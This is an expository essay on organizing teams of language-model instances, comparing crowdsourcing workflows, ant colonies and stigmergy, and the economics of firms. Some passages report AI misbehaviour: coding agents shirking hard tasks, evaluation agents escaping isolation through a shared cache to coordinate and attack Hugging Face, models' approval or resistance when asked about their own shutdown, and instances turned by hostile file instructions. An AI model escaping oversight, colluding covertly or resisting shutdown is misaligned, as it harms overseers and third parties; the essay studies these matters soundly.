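Lin's account is better evidence on that choice, though it comes from a company and has no controlled comparisons. The agents still had equal status after the change from locks to optimistic concurrency control. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and no agent was responsible for the hard problems. A manager would recognize this pattern, but standard theories of distributed systems do not cover nodes that prefer easy tasks.

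Dividing the agents into planners, who created tasks, and workers, who completed them without coordinating with one another, solved most of the problem. A judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. This structure resembles a company, but distributed systems also commonly have a scheduler that assigns jobs to workers. Lin removed an integrator role, which handled quality control and resolved conflicts, because it caused more delays than it prevented. The team had tried models from both distributed computing and organizational design, and Lin reports that not all of them worked for agents.

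Zhu combines the two fields by asking what problem an organizational practice solves and whether agents have that problem too. Agents also have limited attention, so Zhu keeps Simon's remedy but enforces it in software by withholding files and tools that the task does not require. Ranks and careers solve problems that Zhu does not expect agents to have, so the design leaves them out.

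## The case for crowdsourcing workflows as the closer precedent

Methods for handling crashed machines do little about a worker who returns a wrong answer on time. Researchers in crowdsourcing, the practice of splitting a job into small tasks for strangers on the internet, faced that problem from the start. Many of them used Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace where a typical task takes a few minutes at most and pays a few cents.

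A worker on such a platform has a lot in common with an instance. The engagement is short, and anyone who accepts the task can do it. The worker sees one paragraph or one image, usually with no account of the project it belongs to. The requester, who posted the task, sees only the answer. *TurKit* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) lets a program call on people as it would call a function, a piece of code that takes an input and returns a result. Recruiting a worker has also become more like starting a program. Aniket Kittur's 2015 commentary on crowd work reports that the time needed to find one had dropped from minutes to seconds.

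Crowdsourcing therefore already avoids some of the assumptions about workers that fail for model instances. Extra workers are cheap, and the project doesn't rely on their memory of it or their private know-how. But crowd workers still differ from one another and work for money, and some of the methods below depend on that.

### One paragraph in Soylent

Soylent was an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent a writer's text to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) give a rule of thumb that about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks are poor. Some workers did as little as possible. One of them, asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors about *Of Mice and Men*, inserted a single character. Others did too much, such as one who replaced an adjective with ten synonyms. Another worker's edit described the novel as a movie.

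Their remedy, Find-Fix-Verify, divides an edit into three stages. One of their test texts was a blog post about publishers who "are going to have to" offer readers something new. The stages are real, but the rewrites below are invented:

1. **Find.** Ten workers mark passages that could be shorter, and the program keeps any passage that at least two of them marked. This filters out the stray choices of individuals.
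2. **Fix.** Five workers see the paragraph with "are going to have to" highlighted, and they can edit only that phrase. One writes "must" and another writes "has to". A lazy worker can't pick an easier spot, and an overeager one can't rewrite the whole paragraph.
3. **Verify.** Five people who took no part in the fixing flag rewrites that have bad grammar or change the meaning. The program removes those that a majority flagged, so "has to" goes, because "publishers" is plural.

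The Fix stage needs several workers because any one of them may fail. If each of five workers has a 30% chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If they always fail together, the chance is 30%. For five copies of one model, the chance could be anywhere between those figures.

Verification worked less well for cuts than for proofreading. Of 126 suggested cuts, 37 were ungrammatical. The verifiers caught 19 of these but also rejected 15 good ones, so the share of bad suggestions fell only from 29% to 20%. In proofreading, 28 of 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical, but the verifiers voted for the best one instead of flagging the bad ones, and the winning suggestion was right for 29 of the 33 errors that the workers had found. Picking one good answer from a list seems to be easier than catching every bad one.

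Some errors got past all three stages. In a technical text, two workers separately shortened two parallel phrases. One cut the main phrase and the other cut the remark in parentheses, so the phrases no longer matched. In another text, nobody corrected "GUI" to "GUIs" because the workers didn't know what a GUI (graphical user interface) was. A current model would know the abbreviation, but two instances could still make the first kind of error if they edited the two phrases without seeing each other's work.

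### Whole articles and shared drafts

CrowdForge, a research prototype from 2011, applied the idea to larger jobs. Its three steps borrow from MapReduce. For an article about New York City they worked as follows:

- **Partition:** one worker wrote an outline with headings such as "History" and "Geography".
- **Map:** for each heading, several workers each found one fact.
- **Reduce:** another worker turned the facts under a heading into a paragraph, and the program joined the paragraphs together.

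An article took 36 small tasks on average and cost $3.26. Other workers rated the five group-written articles 4.01 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for articles that individuals wrote for about the same money. But the individuals wrote only 393 words on average, compared with 658 for the groups, so part of the groups' advantage may have come from how little effort one person would make for three dollars. That reason for splitting the job doesn't apply to a model that produces 658 words as readily as 393.

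The partition step was also a weak point. In one of the five articles, a poor outline damaged everything after it. When the researchers had workers merge three outlines into one, raters preferred a merged outline to an original in 61% of comparisons.

A designer also has to decide whether workers should see each other's drafts. In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, Little and colleagues used TurKit on three tasks to compare iterative work, where each person builds on earlier workers' output, with parallel work, where everyone starts from scratch.

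For image descriptions, iterative work was rated slightly higher than parallel work, 7.9 to 7.4 on a ten-point scale. The iterative descriptions were longer, and the extra length was enough to explain the higher ratings. For company names, iteration raised the average rating slightly, from 6.2 to 6.4, but parallel work produced the best name for four of the six companies. People who saw earlier suggestions tended to copy them. After the first worker proposed five names containing "chat" for an online chat company, the next two put "chat" in all of theirs.

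The third task was to decipher blurred text. Workers got 65% of words right when they iterated and 62% when they worked in parallel, a difference that is not statistically significant. In one iterative chain, though, early guesses formed a plausible but wrong sentence. Later workers built on it, and after sixteen rounds only 30% of the words were correct. Several people who worked alone on the same passage read it almost perfectly.

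The same thing could happen to instances that start from each other's drafts. A designer can avoid it by starting several fresh instances in parallel, as Little and colleagues suggest for people, and continuing only the best branch. This uses more compute, and it helps less if the fresh instances all make the same wrong guess.

### Programming in ten-minute shifts

Ought, a research organization, ran a trial that came even closer to a team of memoryless instances. It was studying factored cognition, the idea that a hard intellectual problem can be solved by splitting it into many small, self-contained subtasks that someone can do without knowing the whole problem. Ought did this work with AI in mind, since one proposal for building advanced systems is to train a model to imitate a few minutes of a person's work, then have many copies of it cooperate.

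Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, describe a trial that ran from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a site that checks answers automatically, and needed both a mathematical idea and working code. Each would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. In the relay, each player worked for ten minutes, then handed over to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The new player received the code written so far and a shared document of notes.

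The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. This result is better than it sounds, because they spent an average of only 72 minutes on each problem, so many problems had received no more time than one person might have needed. There was also no rigorous comparison with solo work, and Goldhaber and Evans say only that the relay was "probably" less efficient for inexperienced players.

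The longest chain is better evidence of a real difficulty. Forty-one players spent almost seven hours on one problem, and a one-line bug remained in the code through to the last player. The program had become too large and complex for a player to find the bug in ten minutes.

One player reported that some problems came with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and that reading them could take the whole ten-minute shift. The player made the most progress when the notes described a task that made sense by itself, such as building a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players also began labeling their notes so that successors could skip dead ends, and spent some rounds only on tidying up.

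An instance can read ten pages in seconds, so the shortage of reading time was specific to the human workers. But an instance that trusts inherited code can still miss the bug. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the code, and notes from earlier players who hadn't noticed anything wrong couldn't point to it.

Relay players could see everything their predecessors had left. In another Ought experiment, participants instead evaluated arguments by checking individual steps. They exposed some false claims by spotting an implausible step, but they disagreed so much about which steps were valid that the method was unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps.

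### From crowds to model chains

Researchers soon tried these designs on language models. EleutherAI's *factored cognition* reports a test in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, solved nested arithmetic problems. With one level of nesting, it got 66% right when it worked in steps and 15% when it had to answer at once. With three levels, the figures were 17% and 1.6%. So splitting the problem helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly, because one wrong step spoils the final answer. If a chain has n steps and each is right with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that the whole chain is right is

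P = qⁿ

With q = 0.95 and twenty steps, this is about 36%. Current models make far fewer arithmetic mistakes than GPT-3, but the formula applies to any long chain without checks.

In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) had students rebuild six crowdsourcing pipelines with models in place of people. They found that the models could reproduce some of the crowd's abilities. Success varied with the skills a subtask required, how it was presented to the model, and how well the person writing the instructions understood models. Because this was a course assignment, differences between the students may account for some of the variation.

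*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reviews 68 papers on crowdsourcing workflows and 39 on LLM chains, in which the output of one model call feeds into the next. From these, the researchers built a design space that maps designers' possible goals to the building blocks that serve them. The blocks include subtasks such as generating, evaluating and merging, and arrangements such as sequences or redundant copies. They then adapted three crowd workflows, including Soylent's, to models.

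Much of the design of crowd workflows carried over to models. Smaller subtasks are often easier to complete and check, crowd workers and models both benefit from examples, and small changes in wording can alter the results of both. In a case study on fiction, raters preferred stories from a chain to those from a single prompt, but the chain needed more explicit support than the original crowd workflow to produce varied and creative text. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also warn that models are limited in how well they can judge their own output, which matters if a Verify stage relies on them to do so.

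These results come from 2023 models, so they are weak evidence of how well a current model would do each subtask. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) takes up Wu and colleagues' suggestion that established workflows are useful for studying what models can and can't do.

### Variety, pay and cheating

A requester who hires five strangers automatically gets five different people. Soylent relies on this when it bars anyone who wrote a rewrite from voting on it. An operator can follow the same rule by starting a new instance as verifier, but that instance may share the writer's blind spots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that random variation in a model's output is no substitute for the diversity of a crowd, so designers have to create variety deliberately, for example by using different prompts or models.

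Crowd workers also respond to pay. Bernstein and colleagues found that lower pay slowed the later stages but did not reduce quality. Some requesters let workers choose their own tasks as an incentive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues consider this unnecessary for models. An operator pays to run instances but doesn't have to attract them.

Paid workers may also cheat. In the company-name task, 13 of the 14 duplicate names came from the last three rounds for a single company, and Little and colleagues suspected that a group of workers had either misunderstood the instructions or tried to cheat. More recently, workers have begun using language models to finish more tasks and earn more. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) looked for this in summaries of medical abstracts submitted by Mechanical Turk workers, and concluded that machines already produced a large part of such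 text. A requester who wants human variety may therefore be paying workers to pass on a model's output.

An instance gains nothing by cutting corners but may still do so, as Lin's coding agents did when they avoided difficult tasks. Assigning each worker a specific passage to edit is a sensible precaution against this, whether the worker is a person or a model instance.

### When the steps change during the work

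The main objection to crowd workflows came from people who had built them, including Bernstein, the first author of Soylent. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine argue that complex work requires people to change the plan as they go, while a fixed workflow sets the steps in advance. With flash organizations, the same circle of researchers brought back roles and a hierarchy so that a crowd could adapt.

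Part of the limit came from the workers. CrowdForge tried to turn a scientific paper into a newspaper article. Reading the paper was too much to ask of one crowd worker, so CrowdForge divided the job into 31 kinds of subtask, which cost about $100 to run. None of the resulting opening paragraphs or research descriptions mentioned an important finding, that it was hard to predict which songs would become popular. The scientific paper's author remarked that many professional reporters had missed it too. A current model can read the whole paper at once, so it wouldn't need most of those divisions.

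Flash organizations can't show how much of the limit this explains, because they differ from microtask workflows in both their workers and their structure. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite them as an example of careful worker selection through platforms such as Upwork, where requesters can hire specialists. A fair test would give the same specialists a fixed workflow, or give microtask workers a hierarchy.

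But better workers would not remove the limit altogether. Suppose the engineer building a web shop's gift vouchers discovers that local law forbids them to expire after a year. The requirements document is now wrong, and so are the design and the tests based on it. A better engineer might notice sooner, but still couldn't send the document back in a fixed pipeline. The limit comes from the work itself, because nobody knew the right steps when the job began. Lin's coding agents could read far more than a crowd worker, and they also did better with planners.

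Someone or something must therefore be able to change the plan, though it doesn't have to be a manager. Campus Technology's *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes the Knowledge Accelerator, a prototype for jobs too complex for any one person to keep the whole in mind. The system combined workers' findings and used them to issue new assignments. In the voucher pipeline, a rule that lets any instance reopen the requirements would serve the same purpose.

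This flexibility has its own risks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that when crowd workers define new subtasks themselves, poor instructions can cause a cascade of errors or an endless loop. Instances that can reopen the requirements could likewise keep sending the document back to one another. The program would therefore need to limit the number of revisions and call in a person when the instances reach that limit.

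## The case for insect colonies and clonal organisms

Unlike crowd workers, who differ from one another and expect pay, the workers in an ant colony are mostly sisters, earn nothing, and in many species never reproduce. No ant draws up a plan or assigns tasks, yet the colony feeds its larvae, defends its nest and replaces the workers it loses. Needing fewer resources per worker seems to help colonies grow, as it does agent teams. *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification* (Matte, Guénard and colleagues, 2025) links lower investment in each worker to larger ant societies.

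Biology has one theory of why colony workers help each other and another of how they coordinate without a manager. The theory of coordination applies to model instances much better than the theory of helping.

### Why sisters help each other

A worker that feeds its sisters and has no young looks like a dead end for natural selection. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how helping can evolve anyway. Relatives carry many of the same genes, so a gene that makes an animal help them can spread through their offspring. Helping spreads if

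rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between the two. *The Meaning of Death* defines r as their genetic similarity relative to the average among all interacting individuals.

Ants have an unusual family structure because males develop from unfertilized eggs. A male has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter. Full sisters therefore share the whole half of their genes that comes from the father and, on average, half of what comes from the mother:

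r = ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75

The table shows the benefit needed to justify giving up one offspring. *Genetic polymorphisms between altruism and selfishness close to the Hamilton threshold* gives the first three values of r.

| Relationship | r | Benefit must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Half siblings | 0.25 | 4 offspring |
| Ordinary full siblings | 0.5 | 2 offspring |
| Full sisters in ants | 0.75 | 1.33 offspring |
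| Members of one clone | 1 | 1 offspring |

For a clone, Hamilton's rule reduces to b > c, so selection favors helping whenever the group gains more than the helper loses. An operator would likewise like each instance to give up computing time whenever a teammate could use it better.

However, even clones can produce freeloaders. *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites* describes a mutant of the clonal raider ant, a species that has no queens. The mutants look like queens and have more egg-producing organs than ordinary workers. The paper connects them to the origin of social parasites, ants that exploit the workers of other colonies.

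### Coordination through traces

In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé described how termites act individually but build as if someone were directing them. He called the mechanism stigmergy, which means coordination through traces left in a shared environment. When a termite drops a pellet of soil, the growing pile makes other termites more likely to drop theirs in the same place, so they don't need to meet or know the plan. *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* notes that biologists still disagree about the exact cue.

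*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) takes four components of stigmergy from the theorist Francis Heylighen: an agent, a medium, a trace and a rule that links traces to later actions. In a software project, the agent is an instance, the medium is the code repository, the trace might be a report of a failing test, and the rule is an instruction to pick up any open report. Carlini's compiler team worked this way when instances claimed tasks by leaving small files in a shared folder.

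*Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a more elaborate version in which some agents look for problems and file reports, others submit repairs, and reviewing agents decide which repairs enter the code. A manager still steers the system, but does so through the same shared board. The system also checks changes before they take effect, because teams without central verification can spread errors.

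*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instances coordinate through traces when nobody tells them that other instances are present. Four instances of one model each received a short arithmetic task and a place to store notes. The prompt described the store as the instance's own workspace, but all four shared it.

In one run, an instance had to multiply the digit sum of 861298, which is 34, by the digit sum of a number that only another instance had. Both instances looked in the store, saved their own results, looked again and found each other's. The other digit sum was 39, and both submitted the product, 1,326.

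Both instances gave the right joint answer in 49 of 50 runs when they shared a store, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. They never did when their stores were private, so having identical weights did not let one instance work out what the other had seen.

The coordination also depended on one sentence in the prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, the number of GPT-6 Astra runs in which any instance read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The traces were still there, but the instances no longer went back to look after their teammates had written them.

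In the run described above, the other two instances had unrelated tasks but both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", so the second overwrote the first. Copies that choose the same names can easily find each other's notes, but they can also destroy them. *CodeCRDT* (2025) points out that stigmergy does not guarantee consistent results when several workers write at once, so the locks and version checks of distributed computing remain necessary.

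Developers can also create a shared medium by accident. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which agents that were meant to run in isolation during evaluations at OpenAI noticed each other's traces in a shared software cache and turned it into a message board. The evaluation group METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

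Some researchers want to go further, such as Wang and colleagues, who propose a repository that guides agents in place of human-style roles.

### How identical workers end up with different jobs

Traces tell workers what needs doing, but not which of them should do it. Biologists often explain the division of labor in insects with response thresholds. Each ant has a threshold θ for each task, and the task produces a stimulus s, such as the hunger of the larvae. A common form of the model gives the probability that an idle ant starts the task as

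P = s² / (s² + θ²)

The table compares a sensitive ant with a less sensitive one.

| Stimulus s | Ant with θ = 10 | Ant with θ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 6% |
| 10 | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 80% | 50% |

When hunger reaches 10, the sensitive ant is more likely to start feeding the larvae. If its work brings hunger down to 5, the other ant has only a 6% chance of joining in, so the sensitive ant becomes the specialist. If that ant dies, hunger rises to 20 and the other ant will probably take over, without any ant having to notice the death or appoint a replacement.

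The clonal raider ant is a good test case because its workers reproduce asexually and hatch in groups of the same age. In *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour* (2018), Yuko Ulrich, Daniel Kronauer and their colleagues studied colonies of 1 to 16 nearly identical workers, which they marked with paint and tracked by camera. The experiment lasted 45 days, according to Rockefeller University's *Ant-y social*. Workers began to specialize in groups as small as six, and larger groups kept conditions in the colony more stable and produced more offspring per ant.

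In the researchers' model, the extra stability comes mainly from group size itself rather than specialization. In *The emergence of division of labor among clonal ants*, Ulrich recalls that the team expected to need social interactions to explain the specialization. The standard threshold model, with small fixed differences between ants, reproduced the results without social interactions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) later measured such differences more directly in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*. They put a dead ant of another species into colonies of four or eight workers of the same clone and age. One worker met the intruder 14 times and never stung it, while another tried to sting it in 13 of 18 encounters. The differences partly persisted from trial to trial, and division of labor was stronger in the groups of eight.

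Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, tracked 120 ant colonies, some of which mixed two genotypes, ages or body sizes. A model based only on response thresholds predicts that the two types in a mixed colony will diverge in behavior. Large and small ants did, but different genotypes became more alike, and mixing ages had no clear effect. To reproduce all the results, the model also had to include differences in how efficiently ants worked and how much care the larvae needed. An operator who mixes two AI models in one team therefore can't assume that they will take on separate jobs.

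Copies of one model with the same prompt start out more alike than these ants. If sixteen instances all have a threshold of 10 and the stimulus reaches 10, about eight of them will start the same task. Carlini's sixteen instances had this problem when they all worked on the same compiler bug. But a developer can assign different thresholds, for example by having one instance start when any test fails and another only when five failing tests are waiting. An ant's threshold can last for weeks, but an instance's lasts only as long as its context, so the program would have to assign it again to each successor.

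### What a colony of copies lacks

Honeybee queens mate with many males. With 15 equally successful fathers, the average relatedness between workers is only about 0.28. If relatedness were all that mattered, natural selection should favor queens that mate once, because their daughters are full sisters. But in 2007, Heather Mattila and Thomas Seeley compared colonies with 15 fathers to colonies with one and found that the genetically diverse colonies were more productive.

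Psalti, Gohlke and Libbrecht (2021) caution in *Experimental increase of worker diversity benefits brood production in ants* that most earlier reports of diversity helping colonies could have other explanations. They controlled for the usual ones in small colonies of the black garden ant, and colonies with workers from three sources still raised more brood. Under the threshold model, this may be partly because workers with a wide range of thresholds don't all react at once. A few respond early and the rest stay in reserve.

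Disease is the other weakness of clones. Growers propagate bananas from cuttings, so the plants of one variety are nearly identical. In the mid-twentieth century a soil fungus ruined plantations of the Gros Michel, then the main export variety, because a strain that could infect one plant could infect them all. Similarly, a malicious text that gets past the safeguards of one instance will probably get past those of other copies of the model that read it.

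### One tree or 47,000

Pando is a stand of quaking aspen in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from a single root system. Each trunk seems to be an individual, because someone can cut it down and leave the others standing. But by some estimates Pando as a whole is the largest organism on Earth. Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (March 2025) argues that what counts as one AI is similarly open, and that people tend to overlook this because a human body, mind and set of motives normally come together.

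The candidates closest to the case of agent teams are the following:

| Candidate | What makes it the same one | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | The same running copy and context | Who read the forty files? |
| Conversation | The same continuing text, even if a new instance takes it up | What has the customer already asked for? |
| Model version | The same product, as the developer offers it | Which product should users avoid after a failure? |
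| Weights | The same numbers, whatever the name or prompt | Where is an error that training put there? |

Kulveit adds that one set of weights can support several characters, such as a helpful assistant and a mischievous one, and that a developer could train different weights to reproduce an existing character, a little like grafting a branch onto another tree.

The choice matters when a designer sets copies against each other, such as by having one argue for a repair and another against it. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fence. You can easily stage a fight, but a real one is hard because the same brain knows both hands' plans. This is an intuition rather than evidence about instances, and the comparison is imperfect because two instances with separate contexts cannot read each other's plans. But it gives a reason to check whether two copies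 are really testing each other's arguments.

### Shared weights and shared goals

*The inclusive fitness controversy* states Hamilton's rule as the condition under which a trait becomes more common through natural selection, so the rule doesn't imply that similar individuals will be kind to each other. An instance that gives up computing time for a teammate doesn't leave more copies of its weights by doing so, because the operator decides how many to run. The costs and benefits can't be measured in offspring, so a relatedness of r = 1 is no basis for predicting the instance's behavior.

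An instance's goals depend on its training and its prompt, so two instances with identical weights can have opposing goals. For example, a web shop might use one instance to sell gift vouchers at the highest price it can get, while a customer uses another to buy them as cheaply as possible.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* provides some evidence that models don't favor their copies by default. The paper tested whether models would approve a plan to shut them down and give their work to a replacement. They approved 47% of the time if the replacement was an identical copy and 58% if it was an unrelated model. After training on statements that equated them with their weights, they approved 74% of the time for the copy and 18% for the unrelated model. The copy was equally "related" before and after training, so the training made the difference. In another scenario, models without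 this training did show some preference for copies, approving an extra copy of themselves 15% of the time and an extra copy of an unrelated model 0%. These results come from written scenarios and may not match what agents do at work.

Shared weights may still help copies coordinate. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hayler and colleagues in which agents coordinated well with copies of their own model in simple games, but poorly with other models. Kulveit suggests this could happen without messages if a system expects similar systems to reason as it does, and so treats its own choice as evidence of theirs. That helps when every copy should make the same move, but copies often deadlocked in the dining philosophers puzzle, where they needed to make different moves.

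Relatedness can also matter for machines if something like natural selection acts on them. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports that Hamilton's rule accurately predicted when altruism would evolve in robots with mutating artificial genomes. Rewarding language models for their team's results is a rough counterpart to this selection. Avalon-M1's reward depended on the whole team's results, so training could strengthen helpful behavior in the weights that the team members shared. But a developer could instead reward each instance for outdoing its teammates, and training would then strengthen competitive behavior in the same weights.

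To predict whether copies will cooperate, an operator needs to know what behavior was rewarded in training and what instructions their prompts contain. Even copies that learned to cooperate in training can stop cooperating during a task. An ant in a clonal colony needs a mutation to become a freeloader, but an instance may start working against its team after reading a hostile instruction in a file, even though its weights are still identical to those of the other copies.

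## The case that copyable workers make a new kind of firm

An operator can copy a model instance in the middle of a task, along with everything in its context, whereas an ant colony has to raise every worker from an egg and cannot duplicate a forager that has learned where the food is. Some economists and technologists think copyable workers would change how big firms get and how much work they outsource.

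### Copied people

The idea is older than LLMs. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered emulations, hypothetical computer models of individual human brains that are good enough to do the person's job. A firm could save an emulation's state at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. For a longer job, one copy could first learn the background, and the firm could then save that copy and start more from it. The orchestrator in the double-charge example did much the same with the instance that had read forty files.

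Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The firm could also teach thousands of copies by different methods and use the best performer as the template for the next generation. If it deleted each copy before experience changed its values, every working copy would have the original's motives.

Shulman called a group of copies that would accept such treatment a superorganism. In a competitive market, even a modest productivity advantage could let these groups displace emulations that wanted to survive. In a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

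Part of the predicted gain came from avoiding fatigue and sleep, and that part doesn't apply to model instances, which have neither. But fresh starts helped Lin's coding agents, so instances may still benefit from returning to a good saved state.

*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), describes an economy of emulations, or "ems", in which "spurs" do most of the work. Spurs are copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by its close. They cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the employer gives up whatever they might have learned from the job. Employers usually copy whole teams together. Firms in this economy are larger than today's, with narrower job roles and higher market shares.

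Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects favoritism within clans to be a worse problem than family nepotism is now, so he thinks ems will need strong policies against it. In his post *Cooperate or specialize*, he also expects future societies to be wary of clans that cooperate too closely. Shulman expected groups of copies to take over the market, whereas Hanson expects firms to guard against them. Today's arrangement looks more like Hanson's, because instances of the same model version work for rival firms at the same time.

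### Patel's fully automated firm

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, applies similar ideas to AI. The essay, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do nearly anything a person can. Patel is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work, and says it is not a prediction about GPT-5. He expects five advantages:

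- Copy: a firm could run a million copies of its best engineer, or reproduce a successful team for a thousand projects. In his main example, copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers.
- Merge: a central "mega-Sundar" could absorb what every copy has seen, through summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights.
- Scale: each role would cost only the computing it uses, so a firm could spend most on its most valuable decisions. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on its chief executive's computing.
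- Distil: the firm could make specialized versions of its best models and spread the cost of their training over thousands of copies.
- Evolve: a successful firm could duplicate itself, including its culture and methods.

Some of this is already possible with present models. Operators copy instances freely and can pay for more computation on harder decisions, and developers distil large models into smaller ones. Merging is much more limited, because the weights stay fixed during use. Two instances can share what each has found out by exchanging text, but a lasting merger requires someone to train the model again. The claim that whole firms will copy themselves concerns future systems only.

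Patel also expects miscommunication to almost disappear, tacit knowledge to copy perfectly, and workers to stop pursuing their own interests. Present systems give some reason to doubt at least the first prediction. The agents in Avalon-M1 shared weights and could read each other's work, yet coordination still took more of their time as teams grew.

A new kind of firm might copy procedures rather than person-like workers. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history that its author does not offer as a prediction, imagines companies automating one workflow after another with brief calls to specialized agents. In that story, the biggest companies know the most about which management practices work, so they are best placed to start new companies.

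### Why firms exist

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy each piece of work in a market. He answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price and enforce the agreement, whereas a manager can tell an employee what to do. As the business school IMD explains, a firm in Coase's theory grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out in the market.

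Organizing work internally gets harder as a firm grows. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, recount a model that Oliver Williamson published in 1967, in which information loses accuracy at every level of management. If each level passes on a share β of what the top intended, the share that remains after n levels is

βⁿ

With β = 0.9 and four levels, about 66% remains. If better reporting raises β to 0.98, about 92% remains, so the firm can grow larger.

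Williamson added reasons why buying can be risky. One is opportunism, the tendency of some people to mislead or exploit a partner when they would benefit. Another is asset specificity. An asset is specific if it is worth much more in one business relationship than anywhere else. *Structural Dissolution* (Li and Zhao, 2026) lists asset specificity, uncertainty and frequency as his main determinants of a firm's boundaries. Suppose a supplier checks payments for the web shop and builds its software around the shop's records. Replacing that supplier would take months, so it can demand a higher price when the contract ends. Economists call this hold-up, and the shop can avoid it by doing the work itself.

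The table gives the likely effect of copyable workers on each cost, assuming that firms and their suppliers can both run capable instances.

| Cost | Inside the firm | In the market |
|---|---|---|
| Finding someone capable | Falls sharply, because the firm can copy a worker that has proved itself | Falls, because many instances can compare suppliers at once |
| Agreeing on terms | Hardly changes, because managers assign work without bargaining | Falls, because agents can draft contracts and convert data formats |
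| Checking the result | Falls, though a checker with the same weights may miss the same errors | Falls, with the same weakness |
| Passing decisions down through managers | Falls if copies need fewer levels | Does not arise |
| Opportunism | Falls if the copies pursue the firm's aims | Remains, because a supplier's copies work for the supplier |
| Asset specificity | Causes little trouble, because the firm controls the asset | Falls for skills that the buyer can copy elsewhere, but not for data that only the supplier holds |

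Copying lowers the cost of both coordinating work inside a firm and contracting with outsiders, so it doesn't by itself imply larger firms. The savings on bargaining come more from agents' skill with language than from copying, and even a firm that ran a single instance would get some of them.

### Make or buy

Suppose the web shop needs someone to review its disputed payments each month. It should do the work itself if

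m + c_in < p + c_out

Here m is the cost of doing the work in-house, c_in is the cost of managing it, p is the supplier's price, and c_out is the cost of finding the supplier, contracting with it and checking its work.

At first the work costs $600 in-house. A specialist charges $500, because it spreads its software over many clients. Coordination costs $300 either way.

| Situation | Make | Buy | Cheaper choice |
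|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 600 + 300 = $900 | 500 + 300 = $800 | Buy |
| Both coordination costs fall by $200 | 600 + 100 = $700 | 500 + 100 = $600 | Buy |
| Only the in-house cost falls, by $200 | 600 + 100 = $700 | 500 + 300 = $800 | Make |
| In-house falls by $200, market by $150 | 600 + 100 = $700 | 500 + 150 = $650 | Buy |

When both costs fall by $200, the shop saves money but has no reason to change its choice. In the last row, the in-house cost falls by $50 more than the market cost, which is not enough to close the original $100 gap. The boundary moves only if one cost falls by more than the other and the difference exceeds the current choice's original advantage.

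Copying can also lower m. If the shop can run the same model as the specialist, the work itself may cost the shop less than $600. But the specialist saves too and can cut its price, so the shop has to compare the two totals again.

### Larger firms or smaller ones

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, lean toward thinking that AI agents make concentration more likely. They note that many obstacles to a firm's growth seem to come from its workers being human. People share information slowly, and most dislike work, so firms have to monitor them. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can try to remove any reason to shirk.

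Hadfield and Koh describe several ways agents could make firms larger. As agents work, they produce data that can improve them, and the firm can apply each improvement to all of them. A firm with more business would then get better agents, which would bring in more business. Skills that agents learn in one industry may also work in another, and cheaper coordination could let one firm operate in both. In a model that Koh developed with Chen and Elliott, this can cause a sudden change from many specialized firms to a few large ones that span industries. Agents might also speed up research and open new markets. But Hadfield and Koh present these ideas as questions for economists rather than findings, and caution that a large firm doesn't necessarily have market power or harm consumers.

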